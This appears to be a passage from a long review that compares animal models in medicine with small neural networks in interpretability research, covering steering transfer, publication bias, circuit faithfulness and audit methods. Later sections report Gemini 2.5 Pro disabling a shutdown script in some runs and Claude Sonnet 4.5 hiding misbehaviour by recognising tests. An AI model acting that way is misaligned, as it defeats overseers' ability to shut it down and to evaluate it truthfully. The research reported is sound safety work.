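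There is less evidence on reinforcement learning. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studies the reasoning that reinforcement learning produces, using vectors that improve a model's performance at mathematics when added to its internal activity. In most cases, vectors from one version of a model also helped other versions of the same size, such as one trained to follow instructions. This suggests that the relevant directions survive moderate further training. It does not show whether they survive reinforcement learning that is long enough to teach a model abilities its predecessor lacked.

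### Steering and training fixes as treatments

The closest counterpart of giving a drug to a second species is applying an intervention found in a small model to a larger one. The simplest such intervention is steering, which adds a vector v to the residual stream h to encourage or discourage a behaviour, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers usually find v by comparing a model's activity on examples with and without the behaviour. They can't copy v directly into a larger model because the two models use different coordinates (*PRISM*, 2026). They can instead run both models on the same text, learn a linear map from the smaller model's activity to the larger model's, and apply that map to v, as *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes.

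*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly affected the 8-billion-parameter model in much the same way as its own vectors. *VERS* (2026) covers a much larger difference in size. A direction found in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters made larger Qwen3 models reason more briefly and express less doubt at every size tested, up to a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters.

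The steering strength did not carry over, however. *VERS* and *PRISM* tuned it separately for each receiving model, as pharmacologists must adjust a dose, but had no equivalent of allometric scaling to predict it. Reading the larger models was also harder than steering them. *VERS* includes a tool that describes the small model's internal state in words and then reconstructs the state from the description. The reconstruction captured 63% of the variation in the small model, but only 33 to 39% in models with 8 and 30 billion parameters.

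Steering can also seem to transfer when it has little effect in either model. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) discusses an experiment by Agarwal on all 20 ordered pairs of five models. The success rate was 65.7% at baseline, 68.0% with a model's own vectors, and 71.0% with vectors translated from another model. A model's own vectors thus added only about two percentage points, and the advantage of the translated ones was not statistically significant. Even a clear success would show only that the two models respond alike, not that they share a mechanism.

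Changes to training are a more demanding test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. The agents worked on models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters, with roughly 30 minutes of training per attempt. The team applied the best method for each problem to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvement carried over for all ten problems, on a test the agents had never seen. The larger models also did better in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

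These are the most encouraging results on transfer so far, because they cover ten different problems and measure behaviour directly. The increases in model size were modest, though, and the transfer was of a training recipe, which the team ran again on each larger model. Chen and colleagues also improved models of 32 and 72 billion parameters and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but the agents ran new searches for those models, so those results do not test transfer. The team did not check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well add afterwards.

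An attempt to transfer a method across a larger difference in scale failed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. With a weak model of 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one of 4 billion, one method closed 78% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. When the team tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the best version gained half a percentage point, which is within the noise.

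The method relies on the strong model already having a fairly clear preference between two answers, and Sonnet 4's preferences on the new data were too weak to be useful. Wen and colleagues suspect that the one way they tried of asking for those preferences was too simple. If so, this resembles giving a drug at the wrong dose, and a better attempt might succeed. The data changed along with the model, so the failure cannot be attributed to size. But researchers could check whether a large model's preferences are clear enough before starting the training.

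## Publication bias in animal research and showcase examples in interpretability

When a drug that helped mice fails in patients, or a finding from a small network fails in a large one, researchers usually look for a difference between the two systems. But the original effect may have been much smaller than it seemed. Three faults can inflate a drug's apparent effect before any difference between species matters:

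- An experiment can favour the drug. If researchers know which rats received it, they may care for those rats better or judge their recovery more generously.
- Negative results can stay unpublished. Each published experiment may be sound, but their average will be too high.
- Researchers can present their best case as though it were typical. The case may be real and still mislead readers about how often the drug works.

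Each fault needs its own remedy. Blinding reduces bias within a single experiment but does nothing about experiments that go unpublished. Publishing every result doesn't help readers who hear only about the best one.

### Biased experiments and the stroke drug NXY-059

To prevent bias, researchers should assign animals to groups by a random method and hide the assignments from whoever operates on the animals and measures the results. Van der Worp and colleagues found that in most reviews of animal research, about a third of studies or fewer reported random assignment. Some of those studies may not have done it properly. In one survey, researchers who had reported randomization said they chose animals "at random from the cage", which lets the person picking the animals influence the choice.

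*Prof Benchie and Dr Athena* describes an analysis of 290 conference abstracts on animal and cell research, 252 of which reported a statistically significant result. The odds of a significant result were 3.4 times as high without randomization and 3.2 times as high without blinding. The randomization figure implies that roughly 92% of the non-randomized studies and 77% of the randomized ones reported significant results.

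NXY-059 is the best-known example in stroke research. It traps free radicals, reactive molecules that can damage the brain after a stroke. *Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia* pooled 29 experiments on 408 animals, from nine publications. The drug reduced the volume of dead brain tissue by 43.3% on average, but the reduction depended heavily on how researchers ran the experiments.

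| Feature of the study | Reduction where reported | Reduction where not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 20.3% | 52.8% |
| Assignment hidden from the person causing the stroke | 25.1% | 54.0% |
| Rats with high blood pressure | 17.6% | 47.8% |

The first two rows concern bias, while the third concerns how well the animals resembled patients. The paper's abstract also lists blinded outcome assessment among the safeguards associated with smaller effects, but the results section reports no significant difference for it.

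With only nine publications, the same few studies may produce the differences in more than one row, so these differences can't be added together. Van der Worp and colleagues criticize such analyses for testing one safeguard at a time. They also cite a larger analysis, of 15,635 animals, in which hiding the assignments was the only safeguard that made a significant difference.

The first large trial of NXY-059 in patients, SAINT I, found a small benefit on one of its main measures. The second, reported in *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (2007), enrolled 3,306 patients and found no benefit. The odds ratio for limiting disability was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.06), where 1 means no effect.

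Bias cannot be the whole explanation, because even the randomized animal studies found a 20% reduction. As in other stroke research, the animals received treatment sooner than the patients in the second trial (a median of 145 minutes after the stroke, against an average of 228), and far fewer of them had high blood pressure (7%, against 77%). In *Effects of NXY-059 in experimental stroke*, Bath, Gray and colleagues reanalysed data on 585 animals, mostly using data for individual animals. They found evidence of several kinds of bias but still concluded that the drug protected the animals. As *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era* points out, the trial tested one molecule at one dose and time in one group of patients, so its failure doesn't rule out that free radicals contribute to the damage.

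### Missing stroke experiments

Unpublished experiments can leave a gap in the published results. If researchers plot each experiment's effect against its precision, the more precise experiments should cluster around the average and the less precise ones should scatter widely on both sides, forming a funnel. When imprecise experiments with small or negative effects are missing, one side of the funnel is sparse. A method called trim-and-fill estimates how many experiments would restore the symmetry, then recalculates the average with them included.

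Sena, van der Worp and colleagues (2010), in *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies Leads to Major Overstatement*, applied this method to 1,359 experiments on 16 stroke treatments, involving 19,956 animals. Of the 514 publications, only ten reported no significant effect on the amount of dead tissue. Trim-and-fill indicated that 214 experiments were missing. Including them lowered the average reduction in dead tissue from 31.3% to 23.8%, so the published figure was too high by:

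(31.3 − 23.8) / 23.8 ≈ 31%

The overstatement varied between treatments. It was 124% for oestrogens, whose effect fell from 26.7% to 11.9%, but only 13% for alteplase, which does work in patients. In *Systematic review and stratified meta-analysis of the efficacy of RhoA and Rho*, Vesterinen, Currie and colleagues (2013) obtained a similar result for another group of stroke drugs. Accounting for ten missing experiments reduced the estimated effect on dead tissue from 37.3% to 28.6%. The same method detected no missing experiments for the animals' behaviour scores.

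These estimates are indirect, because a funnel can be lopsided for other reasons. For example, poor experiments might be both imprecise and biased towards the drug. Sena and colleagues checked for this and found no link between precision and quality. They think their estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, and some evidence supports this. Trim-and-fill, which has little power when only a few experiments exist, found no missing experiments on NXY-059. Yet Bath and colleagues located four unpublished studies of the drug, two of them neutral according to Sena and colleagues. Direct counts also suggest a larger gap. If 214 experiments are missing, about 14% of stroke experiments went unpublished, whereas van der Naald, Chamuleau and colleagues (2022), in *Preregistration of animal research protocols*, cite evidence that 33 to 40% of animal studies are never published.

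Even after the correction, the stroke treatments reduced the damage by almost a quarter on average, yet nearly all of them failed in people. Publication bias exaggerated the treatments' benefit in animals, but it does not by itself explain the failures.

### ALS treatments retested in mice

Repeating the experiments is a more direct test. By 2008, at least 50 publications had described treatments that extended the lives of the standard ALS mouse, but only riluzole had helped patients, extending survival by perhaps two months. *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model* (Scott, Kranz and colleagues, 2008) reports that the ALS Therapy Development Institute tested more than 70 drugs, including several of the published successes, on 18,000 of these mice and found that none significantly affected survival.

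| Drug | Mice per group, published | Longer life, published | Mice per group, retest | Longer life, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHI-P131 | 24–28 | 49% | 40 | 1.9% |
| Celecoxib | 12–28 | 19–25% | 90 | 0.5% |
| Creatine | 6–12 | 18–20% | 40 | 0.7% |
| Minocycline | 7 | 16% | 48 | −0.6% |
| Ceftriaxone | 20 | 11% | 63 | 1.0% |
| Riluzole | 8–11 | 9–10% | 40 | 2.0% |

To find out why, Scott and colleagues examined the records of 5,429 mice. About 87% died of ALS, at an average age of 134 days, give or take 10. Another 10% died of something else, such as an infection or an injury from an injection, at about 100 days. The remaining 2.6% lived to 195 days on average because they carried fewer copies of the mutated gene. Females outlived males by four days, and littermates tended to die at similar ages. A drug could therefore seem to work if the treated group happened to contain more females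 or a litter with fewer copies of the gene.

These figures make it possible to estimate how far two untreated groups would differ by chance. If lifespans have a standard deviation of s and each group has n mice, the difference in average lifespan will exceed the following amount in about one comparison in 20:

1.96 × s × √(2/n)

If a laboratory uses ten mice per group and counts only deaths from ALS, s is 10 and the limit is about 9 days, or 7% of a lifespan. If it includes all three kinds of mice, s rises to about 19 and the limit to 17 days, or 13%. Several published effects were no larger than that.

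Scott and colleagues conclude that most of the published effects were probably noise, but chance alone is unlikely to have produced so many. Only half of the large differences that arise by chance would favour the drug, so it would take about 2,000 fair tests of useless drugs to produce 50 false successes. Keeping littermates together in one group, or choosing which deaths to exclude after seeing the results, would produce false successes much more often.

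Riluzole, the only drug in the table that helped patients, also failed the retest, so even an accurate result in this mouse model can fail to predict whether a drug will help people.

### A cancer drug that worked on every tumour

Unlike these examples, sunitinib is a successful drug that doctors prescribe for several cancers. In *A meta-analysis of threats to valid clinical inference in preclinical research* (2015), Henderson, Demko and colleagues collected 332 animal experiments that measured sunitinib's effect on tumour size. They could not use 174 of them because the publications left out basic information such as the number of animals. None of the remaining 158 reported blinded assessment of the outcome.

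Sunitinib had a significant effect on every type of cancer tested, which Henderson and colleagues find hard to believe. Correcting for publication bias with the trim-and-fill method lowered the average effect from 1.8 to 1.3 standard deviations, and they put the overestimate at 45%. The overestimate was 52% for breast cancer and 11% for an aggressive brain cancer, but they found no sign of one for kidney cancer.

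The size of sunitinib's effect in animals also poorly predicted its effect in patients. The drug is highly active against kidney cancer in people but had a relatively small effect on it in animals. Against small cell lung cancer, it had a large effect in animals and none in a phase 2 trial. The team made these comparisons informally, without systematically reviewing the human trials. When they pooled the animal experiments, higher doses did not produce larger effects, even for kidney cancer, although some individual studies found that they did. Pooled results are unreliable if the experiments differ too much or too many are missing.

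This review found no clear link between safeguards such as randomization and effect size, unlike the review of NXY-059. But effects tended to be smaller for cancers that researchers had tested in more species and models. This agrees with the stroke and heart research on multi-laboratory studies, although averages over more experiments also tend to be less extreme by chance.

### Registering animal studies in advance

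Preregistration addresses both unpublished results and choices made after seeing the data. Researchers post their hypothesis, main outcome and analysis plan in a public registry before the experiment begins. Others can then see which studies were never published and whether a paper reports the planned outcome.

Leading medical journals have required registration for clinical trials since 2005, but few animal researchers register their studies. Van der Naald and colleagues run preclinicaltrials.eu, a registry for animal studies that opened in 2018. By January 2022 it had 107 protocols, and a German registry had 102 after three years. Researchers had registered only 57 of these 209 studies before starting them. Researchers can hide the details for a time to protect their ideas, and had done so for about 80% of the protocols in the German registry.

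Van der Naald and colleagues suspect that animal researchers will need a push from journals or governments to register their studies, as clinical researchers did. Some Dutch funding programmes already require registration. Registering takes little extra work because most of the information is already in the application for ethical approval.

### How interpretability researchers choose what to show

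Interpretability researchers select their material at several stages. They choose tasks with one clearly right next token, because these are easy to score, and they often choose tasks that even a small model can do. They write prompts from a few templates. They then look through many components or features, and usually illustrate their papers with the ones that make sense to a person.

The effect of choosing the best case is easy to calculate. Suppose a team analyses 20 circuits whose true faithfulness averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and measures each with a typical error of another 10 points. On average:

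| | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Best of the 20, as first measured | 86% |
| The same circuit, measured again on new prompts | 73% |
| A typical circuit | 60% |

The drop from 86% to 73% occurs because luck usually accounts for part of the best-looking circuit's score. Repeating the measurement corrects that error but doesn't remove the remaining 13 points, because the chosen circuit really is better than most. Readers can only account for this remaining difference if they know how many circuits the team tried.

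Whether this matters depends on the claim. One well-tested example can establish that a language model can plan a rhyme before writing the line, but not that models usually plan or that the method that found the example would work on the next prompt. Judging those broader claims requires a success rate, such as the one prompt in four that Anthropic's team reported for its attribution graphs.

The examples used to interpret a single neuron can mislead in a similar way. Researchers often look at the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly and name whatever those sentences share. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) tested this practice on BERT, an early language model from Google. The top sentences from one collection of text often suggested a simple meaning for a neuron, but those from another collection suggested a different one. Each collection covers only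 a narrow part of what people write, so any neuron's top sentences there are likely to have something in common. A team that used only one collection would therefore have no reason to doubt the label it gave a neuron.

A placebo group for this kind of work would be a network that has learned nothing. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random parameters and had a language model describe the resulting features. In many cases the features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained transformers. This can happen because a random network still carries information about which words went in, and a feature that responds to one particular word is easy to describe. A selection of readable features is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned, and so is a high average score unless the researchers also report the score for a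 random network.

### When the measurement creates the effect

Interventions are stronger evidence than descriptions because they test what a component does, but they can still produce effects that do not occur when the model runs normally.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda described one way this happens in 2023. Researchers often change a model's activity along a single direction and conclude that the direction stores some fact, such as which name comes first, if the output changes to match. Imagine two directions at right angles. The activity along direction d differs between two prompts, but later layers ignore it. The activity along direction m never differs between real prompts, but later layers would respond if it did. Neither direction explains the model's behaviour. Now suppose that a search picks the direction halfway between them:

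v = (d + m) / √2

If the two prompts differ by an amount δ along d, they differ by δ/√2 along v. Copying that difference from one prompt to the other changes the activity by:

(δ/√2) × v = (δ/2) × d + (δ/2) × m

The intervention changes the output by moving the activity along m, which real prompts never do. The researchers have switched on a route that the model wasn't using, but it looks as if they have found where the model stores the fact. Makelov and colleagues found such effects in the circuit for John and Mary and in factual recall. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it would also reject some explanations that everyone accepts. They also argued that the examples partly reflected how Makelov's team had trained and tested its directions, but they agree that a successful intervention needs further checks.

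Faithfulness scores have a related weakness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in 2024 that the scores of published circuits can change considerably with seemingly minor details of the ablation. They conclude that a score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

A circuit's faithfulness score can even depend on how it is averaged. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 5 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit alone gives 4 and 0.2. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives a faithfulness of 70%, while averaging the percentages for each sentence (80% and 20%) gives 50%. Neither method is wrong, but a team that tried both and reported the higher score would inflate its result, much as animal researchers do when they choose which of several outcomes to report.

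Using different ablation methods can create a false difference between a small network and a large one. If one team reports a score of 87% for a circuit in GPT-2 small and another reports 60% for a similar circuit in a larger model, the gap could come from the ablation method. Researchers need to score both circuits the same way before they can attribute any of the gap to size.

### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

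Most circuit studies ablate the circuit and check that the model gets worse at the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) added tests of consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter on most examples of the task. It is specific if ablating it harms performance on that task more than ablating another task's circuit would.

They examined five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: sums, logic puzzles, sentences like the one about John and Mary, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every component by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the components and once with individual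 neurons, using two scoring methods each time.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
| Specificity: extra loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit (percentage points) | 0.7 and 5.4 | 29.4 and 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific. Ablating the science-question circuit harmed addition about as much as ablating the addition circuit did. The neuron circuits were specific but varied so much between examples that they barely described the task as a whole. Li and Subramani tried sparse autoencoder features in only one model, where the results resembled those for neurons.

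On most tasks, ablating the circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks did more damage than ablating a random set of similar parts, so most of these circuits would have counted as successes by the usual standard. A paper about any one of them could have presented a convincing ablation without telling readers that ablating the circuit for an unrelated task had the same effect.

The overlap between circuits explains much of this. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. An MLP block processes every token in the text, so removing one may damage nearly everything the model does. If ablation leaves the model unable to do any task, no circuit can look more specific than another. The result is therefore stronger evidence against circuits that include whole MLP blocks than against the original circuit for John and Mary, which consists only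 of attention heads whose roles were tested separately.

Earlier researchers found that in GPT-2 medium, the circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary shared 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as a sign that the two tasks use the same method. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between the circuits for unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions, which weakens that inference, because the shared components may only be ones that every task needs. Researchers who find circuits with similar parts in a small model and a large one should likewise check that those parts aren't simply important for every task.

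The choice of scoring method also mattered more than the choice of task. On a scale from 0 (no shared parts) to 1 (identical), the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A researcher who used one method on a small model and the other on a large one could easily mistake the difference between the methods for an effect of scale.

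### Are circuit claims cheap to recheck?

Sena and colleagues estimated that publication bias in animal stroke research overstates treatment effects by about 31%. None of these interpretability studies provides a comparable estimate. They measure how far a result depends on the dataset, the ablation or the scoring method, but not how many analyses failed and went unreported. The stroke estimate was possible because hundreds of experiments had measured the same outcome, each with a margin of error. Circuit studies use different tasks, ablations and scores, and many report a single network, so their results can't be compared in a funnel plot.

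Interpretability researchers do publish some negative results. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simpler probes at detecting harmful requests, and said it would put less work into sparse autoencoders. But such reports don't show what share of negative results gets published.

Interpretability researchers can reply that they need no such estimate, because anyone can check a circuit directly. GPT-2 small is free to download, and tracing one sentence through it takes seconds. By contrast, testing how one dose of one ALS drug affected the survival of mice took about a year and $100,000 in 2014. The reply is good when the model, prompts and code are public. A false claim about GPT-2 small shouldn't last long if people care about it.

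The circuit for John and Mary shows how useful it can be to return to a familiar example. Makelov and colleagues used it to test the illusion they had described, and in 2024 Nainani and colleagues tried it on sentences that repeat both names. The circuit was thought to work by ruling out the repeated name, which should fail on these sentences because it would rule out both. The model still did well, and so did the circuit, with the same heads and some extra connections between them. The circuit therefore held up better than the explanation of how it works. This fits the original team's finding that a second mention of Mary raised the error rate only to 23%, when a model relying on that method alone would have had to guess.

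But much of this attention has gone to one famous circuit in one small model. Researchers have also rechecked induction heads and networks that combine group elements, but these are well known too. These cases can't show how often researchers recheck ordinary circuits, because we don't hear about the ones nobody rechecked. Rechecking takes few resources, but that alone doesn't give researchers a reason to do it. Similarly, few animal researchers have used study registries, even though they are free.

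Findings are also hardest to recheck in the models closest to the target. Chinchilla and Claude 3.5 Haiku are closed, so outsiders cannot repeat the ablations in either. For now, independent researchers can thoroughly test claims about small networks but must rely on a developer's choice of examples for some of the most detailed evidence about large ones.

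## Whether small networks should still be studied first

Researchers know far more about circuits in small networks than in large ones, mainly because of cost and access. The record of animal models suggests an argument against relying on that knowledge:

1. Small and large networks differ in ways that affect their mechanisms.
2. In medicine, such differences have often made results in one species a bad guide to another.
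3. Networks resemble organisms in the respects that caused those failures.
4. So nobody should use a finding from a small network to predict a large one without testing it in the large one.

### How well the premises hold up

One objection to the first premise is that training pushes networks of every size towards the same mechanisms. The broad method for the John and Mary task did persist across the Pythia models, but more heads shared each role in the larger ones, which probably changes the effect of ablating one of them. The premise requires only that some differences matter, and several do, but it leaves open how often they matter.

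The second premise is too strong, because the failures often had causes other than species differences. Some animal experiments were biased, some negative results went unpublished, and some companies ran out of money. Species differences do explain some failures, such as those of the cancer drug UCN-01 and the antibody TGN1412. Replacing "often" in the premise with "sometimes, and without warning" would make it more accurate and still support the conclusion.

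The third premise is the weakest. Engineers choose a network's architecture, data and training objective, and they can read every parameter, whereas nobody designed the mouse. Toneva (2026) gives a good reply in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*. Engineers don't choose the internal strategies a model develops in training, and researchers often don't know what they are. A language model is like a fruit fly in that researchers must find out how it works before they can learn much from it. But Toneva uses language models to study the brain, and the comparison doesn't show how closely one language model resembles another. Two Pythia models of different sizes learned from the same text with the same objective, so they may be more alike than a mouse and a person in some ways, even without a common ancestor.

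The conclusion doesn't depend on the analogy with medicine, however, because there is direct evidence that a prediction from one network to another can fail. Copy suppression heads work against the right answer in GPT-2 small and in favour of it in Pythia, and factual recall seems to happen at different layers in two sizes of Qwen2.5. The analogy is useful for suggesting possible causes of these failures to check.

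Having to test everything in the large network makes studying the small one pointless only if small networks are useful for nothing except prediction. A defender of small networks might still object that so much testing makes the small network redundant, which is the extrapolator's circle again.

### Peas, mice and tiny transformers

Gregor Mendel worked out basic rules of inheritance using peas, which are easy to cross and have traits that are easy to separate and count. The case for first studying small networks trained on toy tasks is similar. A researcher who trains a network on a simple logical formula knows the right computation in advance and can sometimes trace everything the network learned. The researcher can then see whether the network followed the formula's structure, found a shortcut or did something different in each training run. On this view, researchers first need to learn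 what a complete explanation looks like and can then ask which principles hold in larger networks, so it is a mistake to demand proof from the start that a result applies to large language models.

Mendel's later work shows the limits of this approach. When he crossed hawkweeds, he did not get the same pattern as in peas. Biologists later discovered that hawkweeds often make seeds without fertilization. The rules were general, but it took experiments on other species to find the exceptions.

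The cancer researcher Judah Folkman, whose laboratory discovered endostatin, was careful about what mice could show. When a reporter asked what the laboratory's results meant for cancer research, Folkman reportedly replied that doctors could probably cure you if you were a mouse. Endostatin then failed in the trial described earlier, but the idea behind it, cutting off a tumour's blood supply, proved useful, and sunitinib works partly in this way. The mouse experiments were a good guide to the general idea but predicted poorly how well endostatin itself would work.

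Tiny language models with one to four layers are a middle case, since they are very small but learn from ordinary text. Researchers can use them to find circuits that recur in larger models, such as induction heads, which were first found in two-layer transformers without MLPs. Researchers can also learn how to analyze transformers by studying tiny ones, and early work on them helped establish the residual stream as the natural place to start. But some techniques that work well in tiny models work less well in larger ones.

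Tiny models also let researchers study the effect of size one layer at a time. For example, the name "Claire" may be one token after a space but two tokens, "Cl" and "aire", without one, so a simple induction head could miss the repetition when a text contains both forms. A researcher can look for the smallest model that handles this correctly and work out what its extra layer does.

### A network with 432 parameters

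The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory behind AI alignment, thinks interpretability researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, without success.

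The simplest version of the task has only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC built a network by hand that solves it perfectly with two neurons:

neuron 1 = max(0, x₁ − x₀)

neuron 2 = max(0, x₀ − x₁)

If neuron 1 is active, the first number is smaller, and if neuron 2 is active, the second is. A trained network of the same size works in a similar way, but for some inputs it weighs the two numbers slightly unequally, by about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated how often the network should make a mistake:

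1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

The measured error rate was very close to this estimate. ARC uses "explanation" to mean an estimate of a network's accuracy that researchers derive from its parameters instead of by running it on examples. For larger networks, the challenge is to match or beat the accuracy of an estimate made by running the network on random examples with the same amount of computation. ARC's standard for full understanding is stricter and also limits how many coincidences the explanation can rely on.

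ARC could check every case separately for the two-number network. The number of cases grows exponentially as networks of this kind get deeper, so that approach is hopeless for the 432-parameter network, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of that network's 16 neurons do. They keep track of the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one position. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to analyze the same way. ARC used what it learned from those 5 to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to the handmade one.

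ARC concludes that researchers probably can't fully understand a network with billions of parameters until they can easily understand one with a few hundred. That is persuasive, but partial understanding may not require mastering small networks first. For example, Anthropic's researchers changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from Austin to Sacramento without explaining the rest of the model. AlgZoo also shows that even a tiny network can be very hard to understand, which casts doubt on one of the usual reasons for starting small.

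### Methods, hypotheses and predictions

Researchers can use small networks to develop methods, to generate hypotheses or to predict what a large network will do. Methods developed on small models later worked on the largest Chinchilla model, even though the smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do the task. The clock in the modular addition network gave researchers something to look for in language models. Neither use required the small network to respond as the large one would. Methods can fail in larger networks, as ARC's case-by-case analysis did, but researchers discover this when they try them. The cautionary argument applies to prediction, because only prediction requires the small network to be a surrogate for the large one.

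Using small networks to generate or screen hypotheses is worthwhile only if it saves enough work. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 proposed explanations are correct for the large network. We can assume that testing an explanation in the large network always shows whether it is correct.

| Approach | Tests in the large network | Correct explanations found | Large tests per correct explanation |
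|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything in the large network | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Screen first in a small network that is right 80% of the time | 230 | 40 | 5.75 |
| Screen first in a small network that is right 50% of the time | 500 | 25 | 20 |

The better screen reduces the resources needed per success by about 70% but rejects ten correct explanations. The worse one rejects half of the correct explanations without reducing the resources needed per success. Both would probably reject an explanation of a mechanism that only the large network has. Starting with small networks therefore makes the most sense when they are informative and tests in the large network take a lot of resources, and the reason to do so weakens as those tests take fewer.

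### Starting with the large model

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own. Most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, long chains of reasoning and complicated tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), argued that researchers should instead test their work on tasks with measurable results that bear on a safety goal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda compared the field to biology and said that real examples of long-predicted safety problems were starting to appear. Nanda wants interpretability researchers to examine those examples and judge how worrying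 they are.

The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests had found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers derived a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activity. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken far more research effort, did not beat this method. Google DeepMind cautions that it is hard to tell whether such a change comes from removing the awareness or from a side effect of the steering, so the true rate may not be 8%. Still, nobody could have carried out this audit on GPT-2 small, which shows no such behaviour.

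*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* does not recommend toy models, GPT-2 small or models with implanted behaviours for exploratory research. It warns that researchers can too easily end up studying quirks of these models that won't generalize. It still accepts such projects if they have a convincing link to a safety goal. It also supports using implanted behaviours to develop methods, by testing whether researchers can discover what a model is hiding.

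Researchers can sometimes study a large model directly without looking inside it. After Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script in some runs that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutting down took priority, the model always complied. A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it adds was, but the researchers tested this explanation by changing the instructions.

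One reader of the announcement objected that important discoveries rarely come from research with a planned use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen what their theories would lead to. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but expects too many to do so, because they enjoy that kind of work. A few successful audits can't settle this disagreement about how to divide effort.

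Automation could strengthen the case for starting with large models. If AI agents can investigate each new model as it appears, researchers will have less need to generalize from older ones. Google DeepMind's team counts investigations that agents can carry out as one of the field's successes. But someone has to check the agents' conclusions, which is easiest when the right answer is already known. In AuditBench, researchers knew the answers because they had trained the hidden behaviours into the models. The investigator's success depended heavily on how they had done this, and interpretability tools sometimes made the investigator less successful. Models with known answers, small or large, will therefore remain useful for testing automated tools.

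### Experiments on the target itself

Unlike medical researchers, interpretability researchers can experiment freely on the system they want to understand, which here is the large network. They can run a model on a sentence, ablate one attention head, and run it again on the same sentence with everything else unchanged. They can then restore the head, or make a thousand copies of the model and damage each one differently. These experiments put no patient at risk, and the model serves as its own control, whereas a doctor can never see how the same patient would have done at the same time without the drug.

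Toneva's work shows how useful this freedom can be. Language models trained only on text could predict activity in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound, because words with more letters tend to have more sounds. When the researchers disrupted the models' information about word length, the models could no longer predict the activity. The correlation between letters and sounds had made the models and the brain look more alike than they were, and the researchers discovered this by intervening in the models.

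Because researchers can examine large networks directly, requiring a test in the target network is more reasonable than requiring the equivalent in medicine, where it would rule out a lot of useful research. But outside researchers can't examine the internals of a closed model. They can study open models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which are probably better stand-ins than GPT-2 small but are still not the target. Cost is a problem even for developers. Google DeepMind's team had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro's parameters but tried the simplest methods first, partly because examining the model's internals was expensive.

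The most serious limit of starting with today's largest models is that safety researchers also want to understand models that don't exist yet. The team acknowledges that it can rarely study these directly, and it uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a proxy for more capable models, which shortens the extrapolation but doesn't remove it. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models, in which case a current frontier model will usually be a better surrogate for them than a small one. In case they aren't similar, the team suggests studying subjects that have stayed relevant across architectures, such as superposition, and researchers can study some of those in small networks.

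### Medicine's move towards human-based tests

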